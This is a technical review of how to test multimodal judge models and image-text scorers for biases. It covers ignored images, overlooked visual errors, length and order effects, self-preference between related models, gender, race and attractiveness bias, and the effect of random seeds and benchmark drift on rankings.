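A judge that rates one answer at a time needs a different test. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models rate answers from 1 to 10, then changed part of the input and had them rate the same answers again. The 1,804 samples use images from 29 existing benchmarks, and the questions were meant to be unanswerable without the image.

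Five of the nine changes should lower the rating: blacking out the image, deleting the question, doing both, replacing the question with an unrelated one, and replacing the image with an unrelated one. The other four should not affect the rating: adding a description of the image to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a question that needs none, altering the image's appearance, and printing words from the question on the image.

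If y is the original rating and y′ the new one, the two measures are

drop = max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

stability = 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Suppose a judge rates an answer 9, then 7 after the image is blacked out. The rating fell 2 of the 8 points it could have fallen, so the drop is 2/8, or .25. If the judge instead gives an 8 after a slight change in brightness, stability is 1 − 1/8, or about .88.

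The table shows average drops for three of the changes, and average stability when only the image's appearance changed. The first three models reasoned before rating.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Image replaced | Question replaced | Stability, altered appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | .91 | .96 | .98 | .89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .68 | .96 | .99 | .84 |
| GPT-5.1 | .19 | .30 | 1.00 | .87 |
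| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | .34 | .62 | 1.00 | .87 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | .15 | .25 | .99 | .93 |
| Average of all judges | .29 | .52 | .98 | .84 |

Nearly every judge detected when the answer didn't fit the question, which can be checked from the text alone. Far fewer penalized an answer that didn't fit the image. In one case, the answer had to add up figures from a financial report, but the report had been replaced with an unrelated picture of elephants. The judge identified the picture as irrelevant, wrote that this didn't affect the task, and rated the answer on its internal consistency.

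Reasoning helped most models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised the drop for a black image from .11 to .39. Larger size didn't reliably help, and LLaVA-Critic-72B reacted less to a black image than the 7B version did.

High stability means little by itself, because a judge that gives everything the same rating is perfectly stable. Some ratings probably should have changed, because the changes in appearance include mirroring, which reverses left and right and makes printed words hard to read.

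A judge might have given high ratings only because it had no way to decline. When *MM-JudgeBias* allowed "N/A" as a reply, GPT-5 mini used it for 87% of the answers with neither a question nor an image. But when only the image was replaced, it declined just 9% of the time with a black image and 4% with an unrelated one.

The proposed remedy is a more explicit instruction that tells the judge to break its task into criteria, inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn, and then combine its findings. For GPT-5 mini, this raised the drop from .11 to .37 for a black image and from .18 to .40 for a replaced image. However, the drop for a replaced question fell from 1.00 to .85, and average stability fell from .92 to .89. The average over all nine changes rose only from .61 to .65. The other two judges tested also improved overall, but LLaVA-Critic-7B improved by less than .01.

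### Coherent answers with a visual error

Replacing the image with a black one or a picture of elephants is an extreme change. In practice, a judge more often has to notice a wrong colour, number or position in an otherwise good answer. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* tested whether judges notice such errors by altering visible facts in correct answers while leaving the reasoning coherent.

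Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of cases, and Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, failed in 23.5%. The study also tested each judge directly on the original question about the image. It classed an error as a failure to perceive the image if the judge also got this question wrong, and as a failure to use the visual information if the judge got it right.

| Judge | Failed to see | Saw correctly but misjudged | All errors |
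|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

More than half of the errors were therefore of the second kind, so better vision alone wouldn't fix them. The untrained judges were over 80% accurate when the wrong answer also contained faulty reasoning, but their accuracy was more than ten points lower when the only error was visual. A benchmark full of answers that are wrong in several ways can make a judge look better at checking images than it is.

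The remedy is to train the judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers: one correct, one with a visual error, and one with both visual and reasoning errors. The judge ranks the three and receives a reward of 1 for the right order, less for partly wrong orders, and 0 for the reverse order. This cut Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. More than half of the remaining errors occurred even though the judge had answered the question about the image correctly.

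Agreement with people improved much less. On human comparisons without ties, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a judge based on Qwen3-VL-4B. Much of that gain may not depend on the altered answers. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training samples per version, Flex-Judge reached 64.1% after training on ordinary preference data and 64.8% after training on the altered answers with the ranking reward. That comparison didn't test visual errors separately, where the altered answers might help more.

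### Length

The length of an answer can influence a judge even if the extra words add nothing. Correlating length with ratings isn't enough to test for this. Tam and colleagues found a correlation of .268 in *VisTW* and called it not significant, although their p-value was below .001, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The correlation doesn't rule out a bias, but it doesn't establish one either, because it is weak and the longer answers may also have been better.

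Zou and colleagues measured the gap between a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The gap was 33 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To separate length from informativeness, they had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing, and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by at most about five words. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy gap between pairs where the more informative answer was better and pairs where it was worse shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6. Length therefore accounts for some of the judge's preference for more informative answers but not most of it, and telling a judge to ignore length would probably not be enough.

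A more direct test is to give the judge an answer and a padded copy of it. *MM-JudgeBias* did this with 200 samples and five judges, showing each pair in both orders. Padding influenced the judges more than order did, and some strongly preferred the longer version.

### Order

When a model chooses between images, their order can affect its choice. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had Qwen3-VL-4B pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, and repeated every choice with the images in three different orders. The model picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order for 60% of the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the images it chose an average rating of .77. Random choice would have given .73, and always choosing the highest-rated image would have given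 .93.

Inconsistency across orders was a useful warning sign for this judge. Its choices beat random ones by .14 on the 121 prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders, but were .03 worse than random on the other prompts. Taking the most common choice across the three orders raised the average gain from .04 to .07. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed almost no preference for a position, and discarding its inconsistent choices mostly removed good ones. Users should therefore check what a consistency filter rejects, and check again after changing the judge.

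Image order affects verdicts more on some tasks than on others, possibly because a judge relies on order when it can barely tell two images apart. In *TASTE* (2026), six open models compared graphic designs and agreed with professional designers only 51% to 54% of the time. The models chose the same position for 44% to 87% of pairs after the designs were swapped. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the lower figures may reflect guessing more than position bias. The effect can also be small. In *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.3% of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right.

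Showing more images at once doesn't remove the problem. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B eight images for the same prompt. Reordering the images changed its choice in 62.5% of 128 groups. They also showed the judge three images and added a fourth that it judged worse than the leading ones, trying up to fifty different fourth images. In 40% of the sets, the winner depended on which image they added, compared with 9% when they added near-identical copies of a single image.

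Their remedy is to show the judge two images at a time, in both orders, and add its log-odds for the same image across the two orders. Suppose the log-odds for image A are 1.2 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second. The judge picks A in one order and B in the other, but the sum is 0.8, so A wins. Any constant advantage for the first position cancels out. This method takes 56 comparisons for eight images, while showing them all together takes one.

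Clearer criteria may also help. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B judged only 49.9% of image pairs correctly when their order was reversed. With written criteria derived from examples of human preferences, it judged 79.8% correctly, though its choices still depended somewhat on the images' positions.

### Five tests to run before using a judge

None of these tests needs new human ratings if the user already has some outputs known to be good.

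| Test | What a sound judge should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the image with a black one | Decline to rate the text or give it a low rating. If it must choose between two equally plausible texts, it should be right about half of the time. |
| Swap in a different image | Lower the rating sharply. If the new image fits the other caption, the choice should reverse. |
| Change one visible fact in the text | Prefer the original. A rewording that keeps the facts should make no difference. |
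| Reverse the order of the candidates | Choose the same candidate, or declare a tie both times. |
| Pad the text with repetition | Leave the rating unchanged or lower it slightly. |

For generated images, the third test can change the prompt instead. If an image shows a red car, its rating should fall when the prompt asks for a blue one. Running the judge twice on unchanged inputs also helps, because some verdicts will differ by chance.

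Suppose a judge chooses between two captions for each of 100 photographs, and people have already picked the better caption. The judge agrees with people on 75 pairs with the photographs and 72 with black images. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair gives these counts:

| | Right with a black image | Wrong with a black image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the photograph | 63 | 12 |
| Wrong with the photograph | 9 | 16 |

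The photograph changed 21 verdicts, so the judge is using it, unless repeated runs differ just as often. But 12 of those changes were improvements and 9 were new mistakes, a net gain of only 3.

Now suppose people preferred the more detailed caption in 70 of the pairs. The judge is right on 66 of those but only 9 of the other 30. Always choosing the more detailed caption would be right on 70 pairs, nearly as many as the judge's 75. The judge's 30% accuracy on the other 30 pairs has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points because the sample is small, but even the top of that range is below 50%.

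The user then copies each of the 100 better captions, changes one visible fact in the copy, and shows the judge each pair in both orders. The judge picks the original both times for 40 pairs and the altered copy both times for 16. For the remaining 44, it picks the same position both times, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Average accuracy is therefore (40 + 22)/100, or 62%, although the judge reliably detects the error in only 40 of the 100 pairs.

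Finally, the user shows each better caption alongside a padded copy, again in both orders. The judge picks the padded copy both times for 48 pairs and the original both times for 20. A captioning system could therefore raise its score by repeating itself. This judge shouldn't be used to check fluent captions for small errors, even though it agreed with people on 75% of the original pairs.

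## Checking whether the score favours particular models or people

A judge model can score some systems unfairly even if it examines every image closely. It may overrate captions that it or a related model generated. Its scores can also vary with the gender, race or attractiveness of the people in an image, even when these are irrelevant to the quality being scored.

### When preferring its own text counts as bias

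A model may overrate its own captions because it assigns their words a high probability, both when writing and when judging them. Earlier research found that language models overrate high-probability text, and Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, expected the same of judges that also take an image as input. They didn't measure the probability each judge assigned to the captions, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

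A judge that prefers its own captions isn't necessarily biased, because its captions may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two possibilities for text-only judges by comparing how often a judge chose its own answer with how often a panel of three other models chose that answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated them. Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two judges without the panel might have wrongly suggested that Qwen was biased towards itself.

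Their measure is the average over all questions of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where δ is the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and the other one, b is the bonus that the judge gives its own answer, and σ converts the total into a probability of choosing that answer. If the answers are equally good and b is .2, the judge picks its own about 55% of the time instead of 50%. If its answers are good enough to win 92.4% of the time anyway, the same bonus adds only 1.3 percentage points. A small difference therefore doesn't rule out bias in a judge whose answers nearly always win.

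Small models had by far the largest bias. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Rewriting both models' answers in the same style reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. This fits the likelihood explanation, since the rewritten text is less typical of the judge. However, the panel only approximates true quality. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, and any preference its three members share would count as quality.

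### Twelve models judging one another

Koyama and colleagues tested whether models favour their own image captions, using a method called Philautia-Eval. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Every model then rated all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, using G-VEval's instructions, once with human references and once without. Averaging the ratings over the images gives a table with one row per captioning model and one column per judging model.

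The averages aren't directly comparable, because some judges give higher scores than others and some generators write better captions. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardize each judge's column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then do the same for each generator's row.

This made-up example has three models. The first three columns of numbers are average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the last three are the values after both steps.

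| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | A, final | B, final | C, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .90 | .70 | .80 | .37 | −1.37 | 1.00 |
| Model B | .80 | .70 | .50 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |
| Model C | .70 | .40 | .50 | −.37 | −1.00 | 1.37 |

Model A gives its own captions the highest rating in the table, but the other judges also rate them highly, so its self-preference is only .37. Model C has the strongest self-preference, even though it rates its own captions well below A's. After the first step, the ratings of C's captions are −1.22 from A, −1.41 from B and −.71 from C. All three are below average, but C's is the highest, and the second step converts it to a self-preference of 1.37.

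In the real data, all twelve models had positive self-preference without references. If each value were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, this would happen about once in 4,096 times. The effect of adding references varied widely:

| Judge | Self-preference without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
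| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | .49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 2.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | .55 |
| Molmo-7B | .86 | 2.62 |

Giving the judges a reference to compare with made GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL fairer, but Molmo's self-preference tripled.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described some wood in a picture as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges rated this caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.0, compared with its usual .76.

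These numbers are relative. A value of 3.03 means that InternVL's rating of its own captions is far from the other judges' ratings of them, but it doesn't mean that InternVL's bias is three times GPT-4o's in rating points. With twelve judges, no value can exceed the square root of 11, or about 3.32, so InternVL is close to the limit.

One outlying judge can also distort a whole row. With references, LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that the standardized rating was −3.25. This increased the row's standard deviation and shrank the other standardized values, including Qwen's rating of itself. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's self-preference rises from .49 to .93, so Qwen's apparent fairness was partly an artefact of that outlier.

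Philautia-Eval also uses no human ratings of these captions. If all twelve judges overrate a certain style, the second step treats that shared preference as quality and removes it.

### Relatives and ensembles

Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision all use a language model from the Qwen family. When one of these models judged another, nine of the twelve values were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four models had more positive values. That is suggestive, though nine out of twelve could easily occur by chance.

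The evidence for the LLaVA family covers only LLaVA-1.5's scoring of its successors. It favoured captions by LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30). LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's trained connector and some of its instruction data, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on descriptions that a larger LLaVA-NeXT wrote. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies and have no publicly known connection. Checking for shared components will therefore miss some of these preferences.

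Koyama and colleagues' remedy, Pomms, combines several judges' ratings using weights fitted to human ratings from the Nebula dataset. The table compares Pomms with GPT-4o alone, with agreement measured by Kendall's tau-b.

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8K-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .561 | .615 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | .564 | .615 | 1.31 |
| The same, with Eagle2 | .566 | .627 | .45 |
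| The same, with LLaVA-OneVision | .566 | .606 | −.19 |
| The same, with DeepSeek-VL2 | .564 | .590 | .15 |

They recommend the five-model version because its self-preference is closest to zero. However, it lowers agreement on Flickr8K-Expert by .025 and requires five models to judge every caption. The three-model version looks like a better compromise, since it agrees with people more than GPT-4o does on both datasets and removes over half of the measured self-preference.

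Averaging works best when the judges' preferences differ, because any preference that most of them share will remain in the average. The five-model version includes two Qwen-based models, as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which favour each other. Averaging can also overcorrect. The five-model version rated LLaVA-OneVision's captions unusually low (−.90), even though that model is one of the five.

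### Scoring systems built on CLIP with CLIP

Judges that don't write text can also show self-preference. *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation* (Yang and Lin, 2024) tested whether scorers favour search systems that use related models. Sixteen systems, some of which used CLIP, had searched for images to illustrate sections of Wikipedia articles. Human assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, had judged 9,818 pairs of section and image.

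Yang and Lin replaced the human judgments with scores from CLIPScore, LLaVA-1.5 or GPT-4V. They then calculated NDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing relevant images near the top of its first ten results. To compare the two kinds of system, they divided the difference between their average results by the mean of the two averages:

| Source of judgments | Lead of CLIP-based systems | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
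|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | −11.7% | |
| CLIPScore | 114.7% | .20 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 58.5% | .40 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 55.8% | .43 |
| GPT-4V | 64.0% | .40 |

The CLIP-based systems did about 11% worse than the others according to the assessors' judgments, but 3.7 times as well according to CLIPScore. This is unsurprising because a system that searches for the image with the highest CLIP similarity is maximizing almost the same number that CLIPScore computes.

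LLaVA and GPT-4V rated the CLIP-based systems nearly twice as high as the others. LLaVA's CLIP image encoder could explain its preference. Yang and Lin suggest the same for GPT-4V, but OpenAI hasn't published its design. Alternatively, all the models may reward visible resemblance to the text, while the assessors asked whether an image helped to illustrate the section. In that case, a judge unrelated to CLIP might show the same preference.

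### Gender in captions

In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIPScore recognizes a person's apparent gender equally well in different settings. They collected 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, doing 52 activities or with 39 kinds of object. For a picture of a woman reading, CLIPScore was correct if it scored "a woman who is reading" above "a man who is reading".

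The score's accuracy differed significantly between images of men and images of women for 55% of the professions, activities and objects. It was more accurate for women in pictures of makeup artists, necklaces and washing, and for men in pictures of miners, basketball and praying. A caption that wrongly describes a female miner as a man may therefore score higher than a correct one.

Word-overlap metrics such as CIDEr could not have shown any bias in this test, because each reference contained the correct gender word and the two captions were otherwise identical. The test design also favours Qiu and colleagues' remedy of adding CIDEr to CLIPScore. In one example, the correct caption scored .61 on CIDEr and the wrong one .33, a gap large enough to outweigh most differences in CLIPScore. The sum also correlates with human judgements slightly better than CLIPScore alone on Flickr8K-Expert, with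 a tau-c of .538, but it needs references.

They also tested captions from a real system, FIBER, which got the gender wrong in 6.3% of the images. Correcting the gender words left the captions' average CLIPScore unchanged at 66.2. The original caption scored higher than the corrected one in 53.7% of comparisons.

Average scores can therefore hide gender errors. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found the same with six newer models, after varying the example captions in their prompts. The measured gender bias changed substantially, but average CLIPScore never varied by more than .67 points, on averages of 25 to 35. Gender errors need a separate count, because a high or stable CLIPScore does not show that a captioning system treats men and women alike.

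### Race and gender in generated images

The prompt "a doctor" does not specify race or gender, so neither should affect how well an image matches it. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score* with sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. They scored each image against prompts that named occupations or traits.

Scorers tended to give men higher scores for occupations in which most US workers are men, and women higher scores for occupations in which most are women. However, men also scored higher for many occupations with a female majority. The gender differences were smaller when the image showed a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that scorers rely more on gender when the image contains little other evidence.

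Race affected the scorers differently. HPS and ImageReward, both trained on human preferences, ranked images of White people highest for both positive and negative descriptions. VQAScore ranked them highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. VQAScore therefore seems to associate race with the meaning of the words, because a general preference for certain images wouldn't change with the description. The effect was smaller than for HPS and ImageReward, but a generator could still score slightly higher on positive prompts by depicting mostly White people.

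The images weren't perfectly matched. Some also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, which may explain part of any single difference in score. These details are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the results were similar across three image collections.

### When the human ratings are biased too

Raters can share a bias, such as a preference for attractive faces, and a scorer that learns it will agree with them better.

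*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) examines human raters and scoring models separately. For the human part, 47 people ranked faces in groups of four. They were told that all the images were AI-generated, but two in each group were real photographs. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, even when they were asked to judge fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

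To see how this could affect a leaderboard, they used the participants' choices to simulate Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses. Attractive generated faces were rated 124 points higher than less attractive real ones, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they were rated only 12 points higher, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

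The researchers then edited one facial attribute at a time and measured how scores changed. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four scorers trained on human preferences (PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a similar model called MPS), at .49 to .68. For ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was .30. The instructions for ImageReward's raters put less weight on personal taste, which may explain the difference, but ImageReward also started from a different model.

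CLIP served as a control because it was not trained on human preferences. Attractiveness wasn't among the five traits most strongly correlated with its scores, but heavy makeup was associated with lower scores (−.33) and a more masculine appearance with higher ones (.28). A scorer trained without human preference data may therefore favour attractive people less, but it can still favour some appearances over others.

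Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced a gender bias from ratings to a scorer. In HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, people more often preferred the image of a man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, used to train PickScore, they more often preferred the image of a woman for 11 of 18. Cai and colleagues then scored generated images of men and women doing the same things against prompts that said only "person". The numbers are the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations:

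| Scorer | Difference |
|---|---|
| CLIP, the starting point for the other three | −.07 |
| HPSv2.0 | .60 |
| HPSv2.1 | −.10 |
| PickScore | −.12 |

HPSv2.0 has a strong preference for men that CLIP didn't have, which probably came from training on HPDv2. PickScore stayed close to CLIP. The dataset counts are weaker evidence about the raters, because the images they preferred may also have been better in other ways.

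If the bias is in the ratings, collecting more of them from similar people won't help. The instructions or the choice of raters has to change, or the score needs a correction. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the part of the score that attractiveness predicted. This reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from .33 to .09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The correction relies on another model to estimate attractiveness, and that model may also be biased.

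### Culture and language

People from different countries may expect different things of the same prompt. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) recruited raters in ten countries to judge 3,637 images of local customs. An image of a Hindu wedding might show a bride and groom, as the prompt asks, but no priest or sacred fire. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly criticized problems with such unstated details, while those in Canada and Germany mostly criticized failures to show what the prompt said.

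The best scorer for prompt alignment was UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on human judgments. Its Spearman correlation with the raters was .31, compared with .38 between raters. VIEScore with GPT-4o reached .30, and instructions that mentioned unstated cultural expectations raised this only to .32. Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the training on human judgments reached .17, so that training helped even though it didn't target culture.

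These low correlations don't prove that the scorers favour Western images, because the raters also disagreed a lot and a bias would have to appear as different errors for different countries. Two smaller results do suggest that CLIPScore misses cultural faults. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), CLIPScore rose slightly over five rounds of editing while human quality ratings fell by 44%. In *CultureScore* (2026), its correlation with 45 native raters' judgments of video frames was −.22, although this could be due to chance (p = .06).

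For captions in other languages, the main obstacle is a shortage of human ratings. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, machine-translated English captions into nine languages and kept the original human ratings. Multilingual versions of CLIP still agreed well with those ratings, and the best one did about as well in English as the best English-only version. But this test can't show whether Korean speakers would rate the captions as English speakers did, or whether a scorer handles expressions that a translation from English would never contain.

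### Choosing an unrelated judge

1. List the language model, image encoder and known training data of every judge and every system under test. A model's name isn't enough, since LLaVA-OneVision contains a Qwen language model.
2. Exclude a judge if it wrote some of the outputs, shares a major component with one of the systems, or helped to select or train one of them. This applies to image generators too, if their developers used the score to choose training images or tune the model.
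3. If no unrelated judge is good enough, use several from different families and leave out each judge's ratings of its relatives. Standardize each judge's ratings first, using outputs that all the judges rated. Otherwise a system may gain just because a strict judge was left out.
4. Compare the judge with people separately for each system. High agreement over all outputs can hide a consistent advantage for one of them.
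5. For images of people, change the person's apparent gender or race while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and compare the scores. Do the same with the human ratings, using raters from the groups or countries that the images depict.

Suppose a judge prefers a system related to it over an unrelated one on 58% of 400 prompts, while people prefer the same system on 51%. If the judge and the people disagree on 30% of the prompts, the seven-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it is probably real. A second judge, unrelated to either system, can help explain the difference. If that judge prefers the same system on 57% of the prompts, both judges are probably rewarding something that people value less. If its figure is close to 51%, the first judge's relationship to the system is the more likely cause.

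## Using the score to rank or train generators

Training a generator on a score is riskier than using the score to rank generators, but even a score that passes the tests for bias can rank two generators wrongly. The gap between their scores may be due to chance, or the scorer may be too old to score their images well.

### Seeds and invisible changes

An image generator starts from random noise set by a number called the seed, so each seed gives a different image for the same prompt. To test how much the seed affects rankings, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, had four generators make images for 1,000 COCO captions with three different seeds. In a second test, they took images by Stable Diffusion 3 and added 1 to every pixel value below the maximum of 255, a change too small to see. The table gives the results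 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst generator | 13.7 to 15.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 9.4 to 10.4 |
| Largest change in a generator's average between seeds | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Average change in an image's score after the invisible edit | 0.44 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
| Largest change after the invisible edit | 10.4 | 7.3 | 50.0 |

VQAScore ranked the generators in the same order with every seed. With one of the seeds, CLIPScore swapped the bottom two and DSG swapped the middle two. Zhang and Wan conclude that CLIPScore and DSG are less trustworthy, but the swapped generators were nearly tied. The two that CLIPScore swapped were never more than 0.13 points apart. Even an accurate scorer would rank two equally good generators in the same order across three seeds only a quarter of the time.

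The invisible edit is stronger evidence against the scorers because a person could see no difference. For "A sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk", VQAScore fell from 43.9 to 33.5. DSG's score probably jumps more because it uses written answers, so a tiny change in probability can turn a "yes" into a "no". These score changes matter less for an average over 1,000 images than for a choice between two images.

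Scores vary more by chance when the prompt set is smaller. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) ran one generator with five seeds on 240 prompts from GenEval 2. Its Soft-TIFA score averaged 35.7, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across seeds, so two runs of the same generator could differ by four points.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators to compare ways of encoding the prompt. They found that guidance strength, which controls how closely a generator follows the prompt, could affect VQAScore more than the choice of text encoder, so they used the same guidance strength for every generator. They also replaced CLIP-FlanT5 with GPT-4o as the scorer, because CLIP-FlanT5 couldn't distinguish between similar generators. With GPT-4o, VQAScore varied randomly by up to .003 in either direction.

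### How large a lead has to be

If two generators use the same prompts, the comparison should be paired: subtract one generator's score from the other's for each prompt, then average the differences. With n prompts and a standard deviation s of the differences, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × s / √n

With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of .25, the margin of error is about .015. If one generator leads by .01, the interval for its lead runs from about −.005 to .025, so the test doesn't show which generator is better. Reducing the margin to .01 would take about 2,400 prompts.

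Pairing helps because a hard prompt tends to lower both generators' scores. Suppose each generator's scores have a standard deviation of .30 and the two sets correlate at .65. The differences then have a standard deviation of .25. Treating the two sets as independent would raise the margin of error from .015 to .026.

A generator can also have a statistically significant lead in average score without scoring higher on most prompts. With one seed, Zhang and Wan found that PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL's, at 87.2 compared with 86.0. But PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 50%, so PixArt-Sigma's wins must have been larger on average than its losses. A report should therefore give the share of prompts won as well as the average lead.

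### Scorers that fall behind the generators

*GenEval* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. An object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program calculates positions from the boxes around the objects. At its release, GenEval's judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether GenEval still agreed with human judgments. They ran eight generators from different years on GenEval's prompts, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt. The table shows the percentage of images that people and GenEval accepted for seven of the generators. The last column shows the percentage we would expect GenEval to accept, calculated as if it had always misjudged 17% of correct images and 17% of incorrect ones.

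| Generator | People | GenEval | GenEval with constant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 65 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human judgments for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in what generated images look like. The last column suggests that much of the growing gap would have appeared even without those changes. When a generator gets nearly everything right, nearly all of the scorer's mistakes are rejections of correct images, with too few wrongly accepted images to offset them.

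GenEval's error rate must differ between generators, because a constant rate wouldn't explain why people ranked Gemini first while GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. In one of Bagel's images, the detector labeled a dining table as a bench. It was trained on COCO photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them.

GenEval marked 24.6% of Gemini's images as failures, but people marked only 6.9% as failures. At least 72% of GenEval's failures for Gemini were therefore wrong. Better scoring wouldn't make the benchmark useful again for the best generators, because people accepted 95% to 97% of the images from each of the four newest generators when a language model first added detail to the prompts.

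Mun and colleagues found the same kind of error in a later audit. They had GPT-5.5 check 227 images that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190 of them, or 84%. It accepted all 16 failures on prompts for two objects but only 29 of the 41 on prompts about the colour of one object. GPT-5.5 may accept images too easily, so people would have to check a sample before treating the 84% as GenEval's error. The audit left out images that GenEval had passed, so it can't show how many of those passes were wrong.

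Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three Qwen models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model's scores agreed well with human judgments on images from generators older than the model, and less well on images from newer ones. They measured agreement by AUROC, which doesn't depend on how many images are correct, so the constant-error explanation doesn't apply.

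Soft-TIFA, their replacement, declined less. Its AUROC on GenEval 2's prompts was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, with both using Qwen3-VL. Those prompts come from templates, so Soft-TIFA's questions can cover every detail without relying on a language model to identify the details. *DEPICT* found that VQAScore did better than Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench, whose prompts are freely written.

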